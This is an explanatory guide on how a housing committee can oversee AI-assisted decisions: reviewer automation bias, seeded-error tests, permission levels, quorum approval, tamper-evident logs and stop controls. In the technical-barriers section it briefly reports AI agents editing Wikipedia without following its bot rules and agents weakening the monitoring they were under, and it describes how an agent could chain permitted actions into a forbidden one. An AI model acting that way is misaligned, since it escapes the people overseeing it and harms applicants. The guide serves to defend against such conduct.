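The other common gap is in record-keeping. The *Model Municipal Ordinance* requires a town to publish a list of its AI systems and their purposes and update it at least once a year. A rejected applicant could learn from the list that the town uses eligibility software, but not whether anyone read her file. She can ask for a review if she believes AI influenced the decision, but the town has to disclose AI only in systems that deal with residents directly. If a person signed her rejection letter, she might have no reason to ask.

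The City of Cortez, Colorado, requires staff to keep records of the prompts they use to generate material for their work, according to The Journal's *City of Cortez adopts AI policy*. This is a better starting point than Nashville's practice of deleting archived prompts after ten days. But prompts show only what staff asked the software, and the applicant also needs to know what they did with the answer.

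### A clause for the housing committee

A clause can avoid most of these loopholes by describing actions that somebody else can check. Instead of calling for "meaningful" review, it can require a named person to read particular documents and write down a reason. Such a record doesn't prove that the person thought carefully, which the committee would have to test separately, but a missing or copied reason is easy to spot. The clause should also forbid specific outputs, so that nobody has to argue about whether a system is "fully automated". For the housing committee, it might read:

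> 1. Only a member of the housing committee may refuse an application for a home. Only the committee, voting at a meeting, may offer a home. Committee members must be natural persons and may not pass these powers to anyone else or to software.
>
> 2. No AI system may issue a refusal or an offer, close an application or reduce what an applicant has asked for. No AI system may rank applicants except by criteria and weights the committee has adopted by vote.
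>
> 3. Before refusing an application, the member must read the documents the applicant sent. The member must then record their own name, the date, the system's recommendation, the documents they read and the reason for the refusal. The application stays open until this record is complete.
>
> 4. Only a members' meeting may change this rule, after 28 days' notice to all residents. Nobody may grant exceptions to it.

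## Making human review catch errors

The clause drafted for the housing committee requires a member to read the file and write down a reason before she refuses anyone, but it can't ensure that she notices when the software has misread a payslip. Most rules on human oversight assume that reviewers will notice such errors. Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that any of these requirements protects people from a faulty algorithm.

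Some research suggests that people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

Human oversight can also shield the people who chose the software from blame. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers who used the system. If the seven volunteers on the housing committee let 60 wrong refusals through, whoever bought the software could blame them in the same way.

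Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which moves the burden from the reviewer to the organisation. Before an agency uses an algorithm for an important decision, it must justify that use in writing. If it expects people to check the output, it must show by experiment that they can, ideally by testing members of the public first and then the staff who will do the job. The agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to go ahead. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. On the estate, a members' meeting could decide whether to approve the use of an algorithm.

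His pessimism is more justified for some systems than others. As he points out, organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. But the housing committee's system is wrong about a quarter of the people it recommends refusing. A careful reviewer with the payslips could plausibly do better, and the committee can check whether its members do.

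### Experiments with AI advice

In the experiment closest to the committee's work, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp eligibility. Those without advice got 49 per cent right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. When at least 96 per cent of the suggestions were right, caseworkers scored 76 per cent.

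Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38 per cent without advice on the same questions. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75 per cent to about 30. That group had only four questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right alone.

The caseworkers also couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. The accuracy they perceived had almost no correlation with the real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and their agreement didn't differ significantly between good chatbots and bad ones.

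Training doesn't seem to stop reviewers from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the rest scored 85 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The average includes the three cases with sound advice, so scores probably fell further on the three with errors.

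Reviewers can also pick up a bias from software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people four minutes at a time to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90 per cent of the time. A housing committee whose members treat everyone fairly on their own could still pass on its software's bias.

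Reviewers catch some kinds of mistake far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They corrected 82 per cent of slips such as confused digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong place in a table, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the definitions. Members of the housing committee would therefore be more likely to catch an income with two digits swapped than a child whom the software had wrongly left out of the household.

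Some studies find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the percentage understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's output into their notes. This doesn't show how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

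People who know the work may also be harder to mislead. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. The housing committee's members are somewhere in between, because they care who moves in next door but have no training in reading payslips.

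Reviewers reject good advice as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Military Academy cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, the Los Angeles caseworkers got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. On the estate, a qualified family may lose its home if a member overturns a correct refusal.

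### Older evidence from job centres and child protection

Field evidence mostly concerns earlier software, which produces a score or a category instead of text. Polish job centres used such software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, a third of these people were put in profile III, and the rules made it difficult to change anyone's profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help.

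In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent thought the system should change. The government eventually decided to scrap it. Until then, the rules made it hard for a clerk to move a single mother to another profile, even when the clerk could see that hers was wrong. A low rate of profile changes might therefore have reflected those rules rather than the quality of the software.

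The best-known example of staff correcting an algorithm comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. The workers could look up the correct records, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes their better-informed decisions to this access and their freedom to disagree with the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool.

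Algorithms can also help correct human decisions. In the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored recruitment shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's lists scored at most 0.699. Recruiters who chose from those lists raised the score to 0.791, but recruiters who searched without recommendations reached 0.813.

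### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that shows how strong this tendency can be. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

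An early run of good advice doesn't always have this effect. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this made no meaningful difference to how either group handled the next seven. Either people arrive with a firm opinion of AI or they judge each suggestion afresh. Participants who were sceptical of AI did catch more errors in the experiment.

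In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice about as often with a time limit as without one, but when they gave in under time pressure, their estimates were further off. A rushed housing committee might not confirm many more wrong refusals, but it could make worse mistakes about household size or need.

Missing information is easier to fix. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to a system as its output gets harder to verify. A member who sees only "income: over the limit" can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to find the payslips, add them up and look up the rule.

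The evidence that fatigue reduces accuracy is weaker than one might expect. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered faster as they worked through the 45 questions, with or without the chatbot's advice, but their accuracy changed only slightly, falling without the advice and rising with it. However, they spent under a minute on each question. A housing committee member has about 34 files to review at half an hour each, and her attention could be much worse by the thirtieth.

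Many organisations also make it harder to disagree with the AI than to agree with it. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Beck and colleagues tested a mild version by making half of their participants type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants corrected fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. For the housing committee, missed errors matter more, because a missed error means that a qualified family gets a refusal.

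Finally, a reviewer may see the mistake but pursue their own aims. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) showed that reviewers can shift a programme's results even when they are allowed to change only a limited share of the recommendations. A member who thinks the allocation policy is too hard on pensioners could overturn refusals only when the applicant is a pensioner. Green suggests monitoring overrides for differences between racial groups, and the committee could do the same for age and family type.

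### Changing how members review files

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) examined human oversight of AI in American public benefits and found no concrete answers about which techniques work there. They recommend giving reviewers enough time, training and authority, then monitoring whether the oversight works.

The best-supported remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Green calls it promising. The member would read the file, record a provisional decision and then see the recommendation. She could change her mind, but the system would keep both decisions so that the committee could count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

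Under the estate committee's rule, software accepts the straightforward applications and members read the 240 recommended refusals. A member who receives a file therefore knows what the software recommended, even if the screen hides it. The committee could make this less obvious by mixing in accepted applications. It already has to read the 60 files at the top of the list before it makes offers, so including those would add no reading time. Four files in five would still be recommended refusals, so a shrewd member might guess the recommendation. Adding more accepted files would make guessing harder and might expose a wrongful approval, but each would take half an hour to read.

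Explanations from the software are a less reliable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. It is therefore probably better to show the payslip beside the income figure than to provide a fluent paragraph about why the applicant doesn't qualify. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the policy word for word so that caseworkers can check the rule themselves, but they were still testing whether this improves accuracy. Members should also see the whole file, because the software may highlight one payslip and overlook another.

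The committee should require written reasons whether the member accepts or refuses an applicant. The clause drafted for the committee requires a record only when she refuses. That protects applicants from lazy refusals, but a tired member can easily clear her pile by accepting everyone. Each record should list the documents she read, the fact that settled the case and the rule she applied. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that requiring effort for only one of the two choices shifts decisions, but it didn't test equal effort for both, so the committee would be extrapolating.

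Caseload limits rest mostly on common sense. A member who reads at most six files in an evening needs six evenings to read her 34 files. The deadline has to allow for that, or the committee will reach the last week with 80 unread files and abandon the limit.

A trial with 72 doctors tested a remedy that takes reviewers hardly any time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings from three language models from different families. Again, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.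 The lights could also backfire if the models make the same mistake and give a wrong refusal a green light. An official at Revenue NSW who approved debt orders on green lights was hardly reviewing them.

Paying reviewers more for accuracy looks less promising. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no meaningful improvement. The bonus was only 75 pence, but a larger one wouldn't help people apply a rule they don't understand.

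### A second reader

Suppose one reader catches 40 per cent of wrong refusals. Of the housing committee's 60, she catches 24 and misses 36. A second reader who is equally good and works independently catches 40 per cent of those 36, leaving about 22 (60 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6). This assumes that one reader's objection is enough to stop a refusal until the committee has looked at it.

Two readers are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error because the first did. That's unlikely if both start from the same advice. If the software shows both the same wrong income, for example, they will tend to overlook the same mistakes. If each reader misses 60 per cent of errors and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the expected number of errors out of 60 that get past both is 60 × (0.36 + 0.24*ρ*).

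| Correlation between the readers' misses | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 22 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 1 (they miss the same errors) | 36 |

In the last row, the second reader has doubled the work and found nothing new. Agreement between the readers wouldn't reveal this problem. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the quality of people's work when they have all seen the same suggestions. They cite research in which errors were more systematic after machine suggestions than when people worked alone.

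The second reader should work from the applicant's documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reader's decision. Both readers will still miss some mistakes, because some files confuse everyone and both may misunderstand the same rule. Pairing people with different views helps, so a member who argued against buying the software might make a good second reader.

Reading all 240 files twice takes 240 hours, or about 34 for each member. That is well under the 600 hours it would take to read every application once. If the committee can't spare the time, it could reserve second readings for files that depend on household size, medical need or another rule that requires judgment, since a single reader is most likely to miss errors there.

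### What an override rate can show

Some regulators rightly treat constant agreement with a system as a warning sign. If the housing committee changed none of the 240 recommendations, it would correct none of the 60 errors. But a higher override rate doesn't prove that the review is good, because it includes bad changes as well as good ones.

To interpret the override rate, the committee needs to estimate how often the software is wrong. It can do this with a *blind check*, in which people who haven't seen the recommendations or the members' decisions judge the same files from the original documents. Suppose the software recommended 240 refusals, the blind check finds that 25 per cent of them (60) were wrong, and the members overrode 10 per cent (24). The members corrected at most 40 per cent of the errors (24 ÷ 60). If six of their changes were mistakes, they corrected 30 per cent (18 ÷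 60).

Blind-checking all 240 files would take another 120 hours. A random sample of 80 would take 40 hours but give a less precise estimate. If 20 of the 80 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 17 to 36 per cent, and the maximum share of errors corrected would fall from about 60 per cent at the lowest rate to about 28 per cent at the highest. The blind readers can be wrong too, so two of them should discuss any file on which they disagree with the members.

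The committee shouldn't set a target for overrides. Members who had to change a quarter of the recommendations could meet the target by accepting every fourth applicant. A falling override rate might mean that the supplier has improved the software or that the members have stopped reading. As Green argues, a body that trusts its software only if people regularly override it should improve the software or stop using it.

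### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A *seeded error* is a deliberately wrong recommendation that someone places among real ones to test whether reviewers notice it. Because the person who planted it knows the right answer, the committee can use seeded errors to measure directly how often reviewers catch mistakes, which it can't do with the override rate.

Nobody should do this with a real applicant's file, since a missed seed could become a real refusal. The medical trials used written cases instead, and the committee can do much the same with invented applicants:

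1. Someone who doesn't review applications, such as the estate's secretary, writes 50 fictional applications that qualify under the policy. Two people check each one.
2. The secretary attaches a wrong recommendation to refuse and mixes the files into the real pile. A sealed list records which they are.
3. The members know that a test will happen this year, but not when or with which files.
4. After the members have decided, and before anyone ranks applicants or sends a letter, the secretary removes the fictional files and counts how many the members accepted.

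The committee has to set aside 25 hours to read the 50 extra files, so that real applicants don't wait longer or get a more tired reader.

The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. If all 50 are swapped digits, the members could catch 80 per cent of them and still miss most of the mistakes about who belongs to a household. The blind check can show which kinds of error to plant and in what proportions. The secretary should also add some fictional applicants who don't qualify, with correct recommendations to refuse them. Otherwise, a member who accepts everybody will get full marks.

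The test may still overstate how well members catch errors. Adding 50 seeds raises the share of recommended refusals that are wrong from the usual 25 per cent to 38 per cent (110 of 290), and people who keep finding mistakes may look harder. Spreading the seeds over the year would make them harder to notice.

Suppose the members catch 20 of the 50, or 40 per cent. With a sample that small, chance matters. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses the observed share *p*, the number of seeds *n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

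(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 28 to 54 per cent. If the members catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, they miss between about 28 and 43 of the 60 wrong refusals.

The result applies to the committee as a whole, because each member would see only about seven seeds. Someone who caught three of seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 16 to 75 per cent, which is too uncertain to justify removing them. Members who feared removal might also start hunting for seeds instead of reading applications.

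If two people read every file, the same test measures their independence. With two independent readers who each miss 60 per cent of errors, about 18 of the 50 seeded errors should get past both. If 25 do, the readers' misses have a correlation of nearly 0.6, and the committee should find out what they are sharing.

### When to suspend the system

The pass mark is a choice between values, so the estate's members should vote on it before the test. If the mark were set afterwards, the committee would be tempted to pick one it had just reached. The easiest way to set the mark is to start from the number of wrong refusals the estate will tolerate. If it will tolerate 12 a year and the software produces 60, reviewers have to catch 48, or 80 per cent. Two independent readers could manage that if each caught about 55 per cent.

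With 50 seeds and a mark of 80 per cent, the Wilson interval gives three outcomes:

| Seeds caught | 95 per cent interval | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or fewer | Entirely below 80 per cent | Suspend |
| 35 to 45 | Includes 80 per cent | Add a second reader and test again |
| 46 or more | Entirely above 80 per cent | Continue |

A committee that caught 20 would have to suspend the system. It should also suspend the system if its result falls in the middle band and it can't find a second reader, because applicants shouldn't bear the risk of an unclear result.

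Suspension has to start with the current batch, in which about 36 real applicants have probably been wrongly refused. Their letters haven't gone out yet. Before anyone posts them, different members should review all the refusals again from the original documents. The software can keep accepting applications that meet every fixed limit, as long as checks on those acceptances are satisfactory, but it should stop recommending refusals. Members would decide the remaining files without its advice.

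The committee can then repeat the test with new fictional files and no recommendations. If members caught 20 of 50 errors with the recommendations and catch 40 of 50 without them, the recommendations are making review worse, and the committee should stop using them until the supplier has fixed the software. If members still catch only 20, the cause is more likely to be the policy, the forms or the workload. A better model might then reduce the number of wrong refusals, but it wouldn't help members spot those that remained.

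Better software also reduces the share of errors that reviewers must catch. If an update cut the wrong refusals from 60 to 24, reviewers would need to catch only half of them to stay within the limit of 12. The committee should confirm the improvement with a new blind check before it lowers the pass mark, and present both results to the members' meeting that decides whether to switch the recommendations back on.

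## Technical barriers between advice and action

The housing committee now has a rule about who may refuse an application and a way to test the members who do. Neither would stop its software from posting 240 letters tonight. Whether it can send them depends on the access its account has, such as which records it can change and whether it has the password to the mail system.

Telling a system not to decide is a weaker safeguard than removing its ability to act, because the system has to follow the instruction every time. Suppose the housing system takes ten actions on each of its 1,200 applications a year and misreads its instructions once in every 10,000 actions. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If the system's account can't send mail, an attempt to send a letter after a misread instruction only produces an error message.

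A rule can do little by itself, as Wikipedia's experience in 2026 shows. The site allows bots, programs that edit pages, only if their operators disclose them and community editors approve them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the nonprofit running the site found OpenAI's agents had tried to edit pages without following those rules. Some of the edits were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The edits were never published, but the foundation discovered them only because it investigated after reports of rogue agents elsewhere.

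Denying the software the means to act can also fail if it has another route to the same result. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, sets a strict standard: a forbidden action must stay impossible even when an agent combines several permitted ones. Suppose the housing system can't send letters but can change an applicant's status, and every night a mail program writes to everyone whose status is "refused". The system can then refuse an applicant by changing their status, because the mail program will send the letter. The committee should trace each letter, payment and tenancy back to every account that can trigger it.

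### Read, draft, submit, execute

Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, sorts AI agents by how much authority they have, from reading records to signing transactions alone. Blockchains are a harsh place to get this wrong, because nobody can simply undo a payment and anyone who holds the key can spend the money. A community body can use a simpler version with four levels:

| Level | What the housing system could do | What could still go wrong |
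|---|---|---|
| Read | Open applications and the allocation policy | It passes on private details |
| Draft | Write a list or a letter in its own folder | Members adopt a bad draft |
| Submit | Put a finished list before the committee | It replaces a list that members have already read |
| Execute | Send offers, change tenancy records, pay money | A family loses a home before anyone notices |

The system needs the first three levels to help with offers. It needs permission to execute only for actions the committee has chosen to automate, such as marking an application as eligible, so the permission should name those actions. Algithami's survey covers several ways to narrow this permission, including lists of approved actions and spending limits.

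The AI also needs its own account. An assistant built into office software often works through the account of whoever opens it. If the chair opens it, the assistant may be able to do anything she can do, and the records will show its actions under her name.

### One allocation, step by step

Suppose the system has ranked the eligible applicants, the applicants have corrected their details, and members have read the top 60 files. The offers could then go out like this:

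1. **The AI submits a list of 60 offers.** The committee's software stores it and calculates a *hash*, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the contents. If anyone changes one flat number, the hash changes too.
2. **Four of the seven members sign that exact version.** This is *quorum approval*, a technical requirement that a set number of authorised people approve an action before it can run. The committee votes at a meeting, and at least four members who voted in favour sign the hash from their own devices. If somebody corrects a name afterwards, the signatures no longer match and the members have to sign again.
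3. **Everyone waits 72 hours.** The secretary tells all the ranked applicants whether they are in line for an offer. Any applicant or committee member can object, which puts the affected offer on hold. A hold needs no new signatures, but giving the home to somebody else does.
4. **A separate program sends the letters.** It contains no AI, and it alone has the mail password. It checks the hash, the four signatures and the time, then sends the offers on the signed list, except those on hold.

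With a quorum of *k* out of *n* members, *k* people can approve a list, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by refusing to sign. If the quorum is six of seven, two members on holiday could hold up every offer. With four of seven, approving and blocking each take four members, so three who have found a mistake can't stop the list by withholding their signatures. A single objection in step 3 should therefore be enough to hold an offer.

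The 72 hours are mainly for catching late mistakes, such as a ground-floor flat going to the wrong family. That is too little time for an applicant to find a missing payslip, so it can't replace the two weeks for correcting details. The 72 hours should start when the notices arrive and exclude weekends.

The program also needs a log. To make it tamper-evident, the software includes the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

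*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *H* is the function that produces the hash, and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later one. Blockchains link their records in the same way, as Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) explain in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, and add a contest that makes recalculating the chain very expensive. The committee can do without a blockchain by printing the latest hash in its monthly minutes, since a rewritten log will no longer match it. This reveals later changes, but it can't show that an entry was true when somebody made it.

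The AI's account shouldn't be able to edit the log or switch it off. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

Finally, the committee needs a stop control that suspends the mail program's account, so that the control works whatever the AI does next. One member should be able to use it, but restarting the program should require four. Homes stand empty while the program is off, so the committee should meet within days of a stop.

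### How these barriers fail

Four signatures prove that four people approved a particular list, but not that anyone read it. Extra signers help only if they read the list independently. If each has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a wrong offer, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of four independent readers will notice it (1 − 0.6⁴). If three of them sign because the first one did, the chance stays at 40 per cent. Approval fatigue makes members more likely to sign without reading, which lowers the chance towards 40 per cent.

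An error can get through several checks. In February 2026, Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, lost $1.78 million after a configuration mistake priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Xia and colleagues report that a related code change had passed an AI review, a human review and reportedly an outside audit. A label on the change showed that a programmer had used Claude, Anthropic's AI, but Moonwell blamed the configuration and didn't attribute the loss to AI-written code.

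A supplier with administrator rights can bypass the quorum. If the company that hosts the housing software can reset four members' passwords, one of its technicians can produce all four signatures. The quorum can fail even if the technician is honest, because somebody could steal her password or an update could switch on a feature that sends letters automatically.

A contract can forbid the supplier to do these things, but it doesn't make them technically impossible. The committee can keep the signing keys on members' own devices and leave the supplier's account closed until a member opens it for a fixed time. Changes to the mail program or the list of signers should need the same four signatures and 72 hours as the offers. Few volunteer committees can run their own servers, though, so most will still have to trust the supplier to some extent.

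*Emergency powers* are dangerous because they are designed to bypass the other barriers. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let a two-thirds vote pass and carry out a proposal after one day. In April 2022 an attacker briefly borrowed enough tokens to reach that majority and passed a proposal that handed over the project's funds, causing a loss of about $180 million.

On the estate, the more likely danger is that skipping the 72-hour delay becomes a habit. Suppose a fire leaves a family homeless on a Friday night and the chair skips the delay to give them an empty flat. Nobody would object, but the next month she skips it because a tenant wants to move before term starts, and by the end of the year most offers are "urgent". The committee's rule allows no exceptions for offers. The committee can keep it that way by letting the chair lend the family a flat for two weeks while the committee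 decides who gets it permanently. Each loan should be counted in the log and the total reported to the members' meeting.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have used bots since 2002, and their process for approving bots is a good model for a community with little money. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to have a separate account whose name makes clear that it is automated. The operator must repair any damage the bot does.

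The operator first files a public request describing the exact task. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced, community-approved users, normally allows a short trial, and the operator checks the bot's edits. If the trial works and the community supports the task, the group approves it. A bureaucrat, a user who can assign account rights, then gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so the edits have to be checked before the account receives it.

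Approval covers only that task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. This rule would help with assistants that gradually take on a larger role. Approval also expires if the bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years.

Under the policy, bots shouldn't normally make unsupervised changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections. The community can make exceptions, for example for a bot that removes vandalism with a rate of false alarms that people have agreed to accept. Bots shouldn't put people into categories at all, and a human should check the list of articles before a bot adds a sensitive category to them.

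Speed limits give people time to review what a program does. Bots generally stay below 20 edits a minute unless they have explicit approval to go faster, and a bot on trial must run slowly enough for people to check its work. The housing committee could limit its mail program to ten letters an hour, so that a mistake noticed after an hour would affect about ten families instead of 60.

Any administrator may immediately block a bot that runs without approval. Some operators also let other users switch a bot off by editing a page that it checks. This is convenient but, unlike a block, it works only if the bot reads the page and stops.

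Wikipedia is vulnerable because almost anybody can edit it, so an unapproved program can try to edit from an ordinary account, and volunteers have to notice it. A housing committee can instead deny software any access until somebody grants it.

### Delays, vetoes and rules in code

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, build many of these barriers into code. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A member submits a proposal, others discuss it, and token holders vote. If enough of them take part and approve, a program on the blockchain carries out the decision. Some DAOs add a period in which members can object or leave before a decision becomes final.

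Lido, which manages deposits of the cryptocurrency ether, introduced an unusual version in 2025. Holders of its governance token vote, but depositors can lock up their deposit tokens in protest. Once 1 per cent of the total is locked up, the delay before a decision takes effect starts to grow. At 10 per cent, the decision can't go ahead until the protesters have had a chance to withdraw their money. This lets depositors delay decisions that affect them, even if they have no vote. The estate's 72-hour objection period does something similar for applicants, who have no vote on the committee.

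Other DAOs use "optimistic governance", in which a proposal passes unless enough people object. Ballandies and colleagues note that this saves voters effort but may let contentious proposals pass with too little scrutiny. If the housing committee let every list pass unless four members objected, a list would go out even if nobody had opened it. The 72-hour period is safer because it comes after four people have actively approved the list.

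Delaying an action is also much less disruptive than reversing it. In 2016 a hacker exploited a bug to take a large sum from The DAO, a fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the community agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. A minority refused and carried on with the original, now known as Ethereum Classic. So even a supposedly permanent record can change if enough people want it to, but in this case the change split the community.

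Communities without a blockchain can also put their procedures into software. In 2020, Amy Zhang, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein presented PolicyKit, which lets an online community write its rules as short programs and runs them on platforms such as Slack and Reddit. For example, a forum could require three of its five moderators to approve a ban, and set a separate procedure for changing that rule. The platform's owner can still override the result.

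### AI agents as voters

In a DAO, a program with a key and some tokens can vote, so an AI agent might take part in the approval itself. To test how such a voter would behave, Capponi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the details of 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, along with forum discussions, market data and voting patterns. The model's choice matched the outcome 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 76.6 per cent for people who had voted at least five times.

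Most of those votes were easy to predict, because the winning option received an average of 94 per cent of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60 per cent or less, the AI matched only 54.2 per cent of outcomes. Even when those proposals had only two options, it matched 58 per cent, not much better than a coin toss. A newer model might do better.

The AI agent's prompt also included an instruction to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. Whoever writes such a prompt is choosing between values for every vote the agent casts. A DAO whose members cared more about protecting small savers would need a different prompt, and the members should vote on it.

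Xia and colleagues propose a cap on the combined voting power of AI agents:

Σ *w*(AI agents) ≤ *τ* × Σ *w*(all participants)

Here *w* is voting weight and *τ* is the largest share that agents may hold, such as 10 per cent. They found no DAO that enforces such a cap, and none of the five AI governance systems they discuss was in use in a working DAO with real stakes. The fully AI-run organisation that some writers propose is therefore still a long way off.

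Low turnout would undermine the cap as written. Xia and colleagues cite research that puts average participation in DAO votes at 6.3 per cent. Suppose people cast 63 of every 1,000 possible votes and AI agents hold 100, the most that a 10 per cent cap allows. If the agents all vote the same way, they always win. The cap should instead apply to votes cast. Agents could then cast at most *τ*/(1 − *τ*) times as many votes as people do, which is seven votes in this example.

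Enforcing either version requires telling AI voters from human ones, and no current standard does that reliably. One operator can open many accounts. People can also delegate their votes to the same agent, or ask an AI how to vote and click the button themselves. A housing co-operative knows its members by name and can give each of them one vote, but it still can't stop 200 members from following the same chatbot.

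### A gate that depends on the rules

Approving every action by hand is too slow for a large forum. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) propose automating moderation only in communities whose written rules give clear enough answers. Both work at Reddit, and they tested the idea only on past moderation decisions.

Their method uses a second AI model as an auditor. The auditor receives a post, the rules and a proposed decision to remove or approve the post, and must cite a rule before judging the decision. A decision is defensible if the rules clearly authorise it, or if they are ambiguous but could reasonably support it. The *defensibility index* is the share of decisions that pass this test. The *ambiguity index* is the share that the auditor classifies as ambiguous, meaning that the rules could also support the opposite decision. The gate opens for a community with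 at least 25 decisions, a defensibility index of at least 0.90 and an ambiguity index of at most 0.15, and people make the decisions in all other communities.

Of the 270 communities with enough decisions, 165 did well on both measures. Another 65 had mostly defensible decisions but ambiguous rules, and in the remaining 40, about a third of the decisions were indefensible. O'Herlihy and Català report that the gate would automate 78.6 per cent of decisions and reduce risk by 64.9 per cent.

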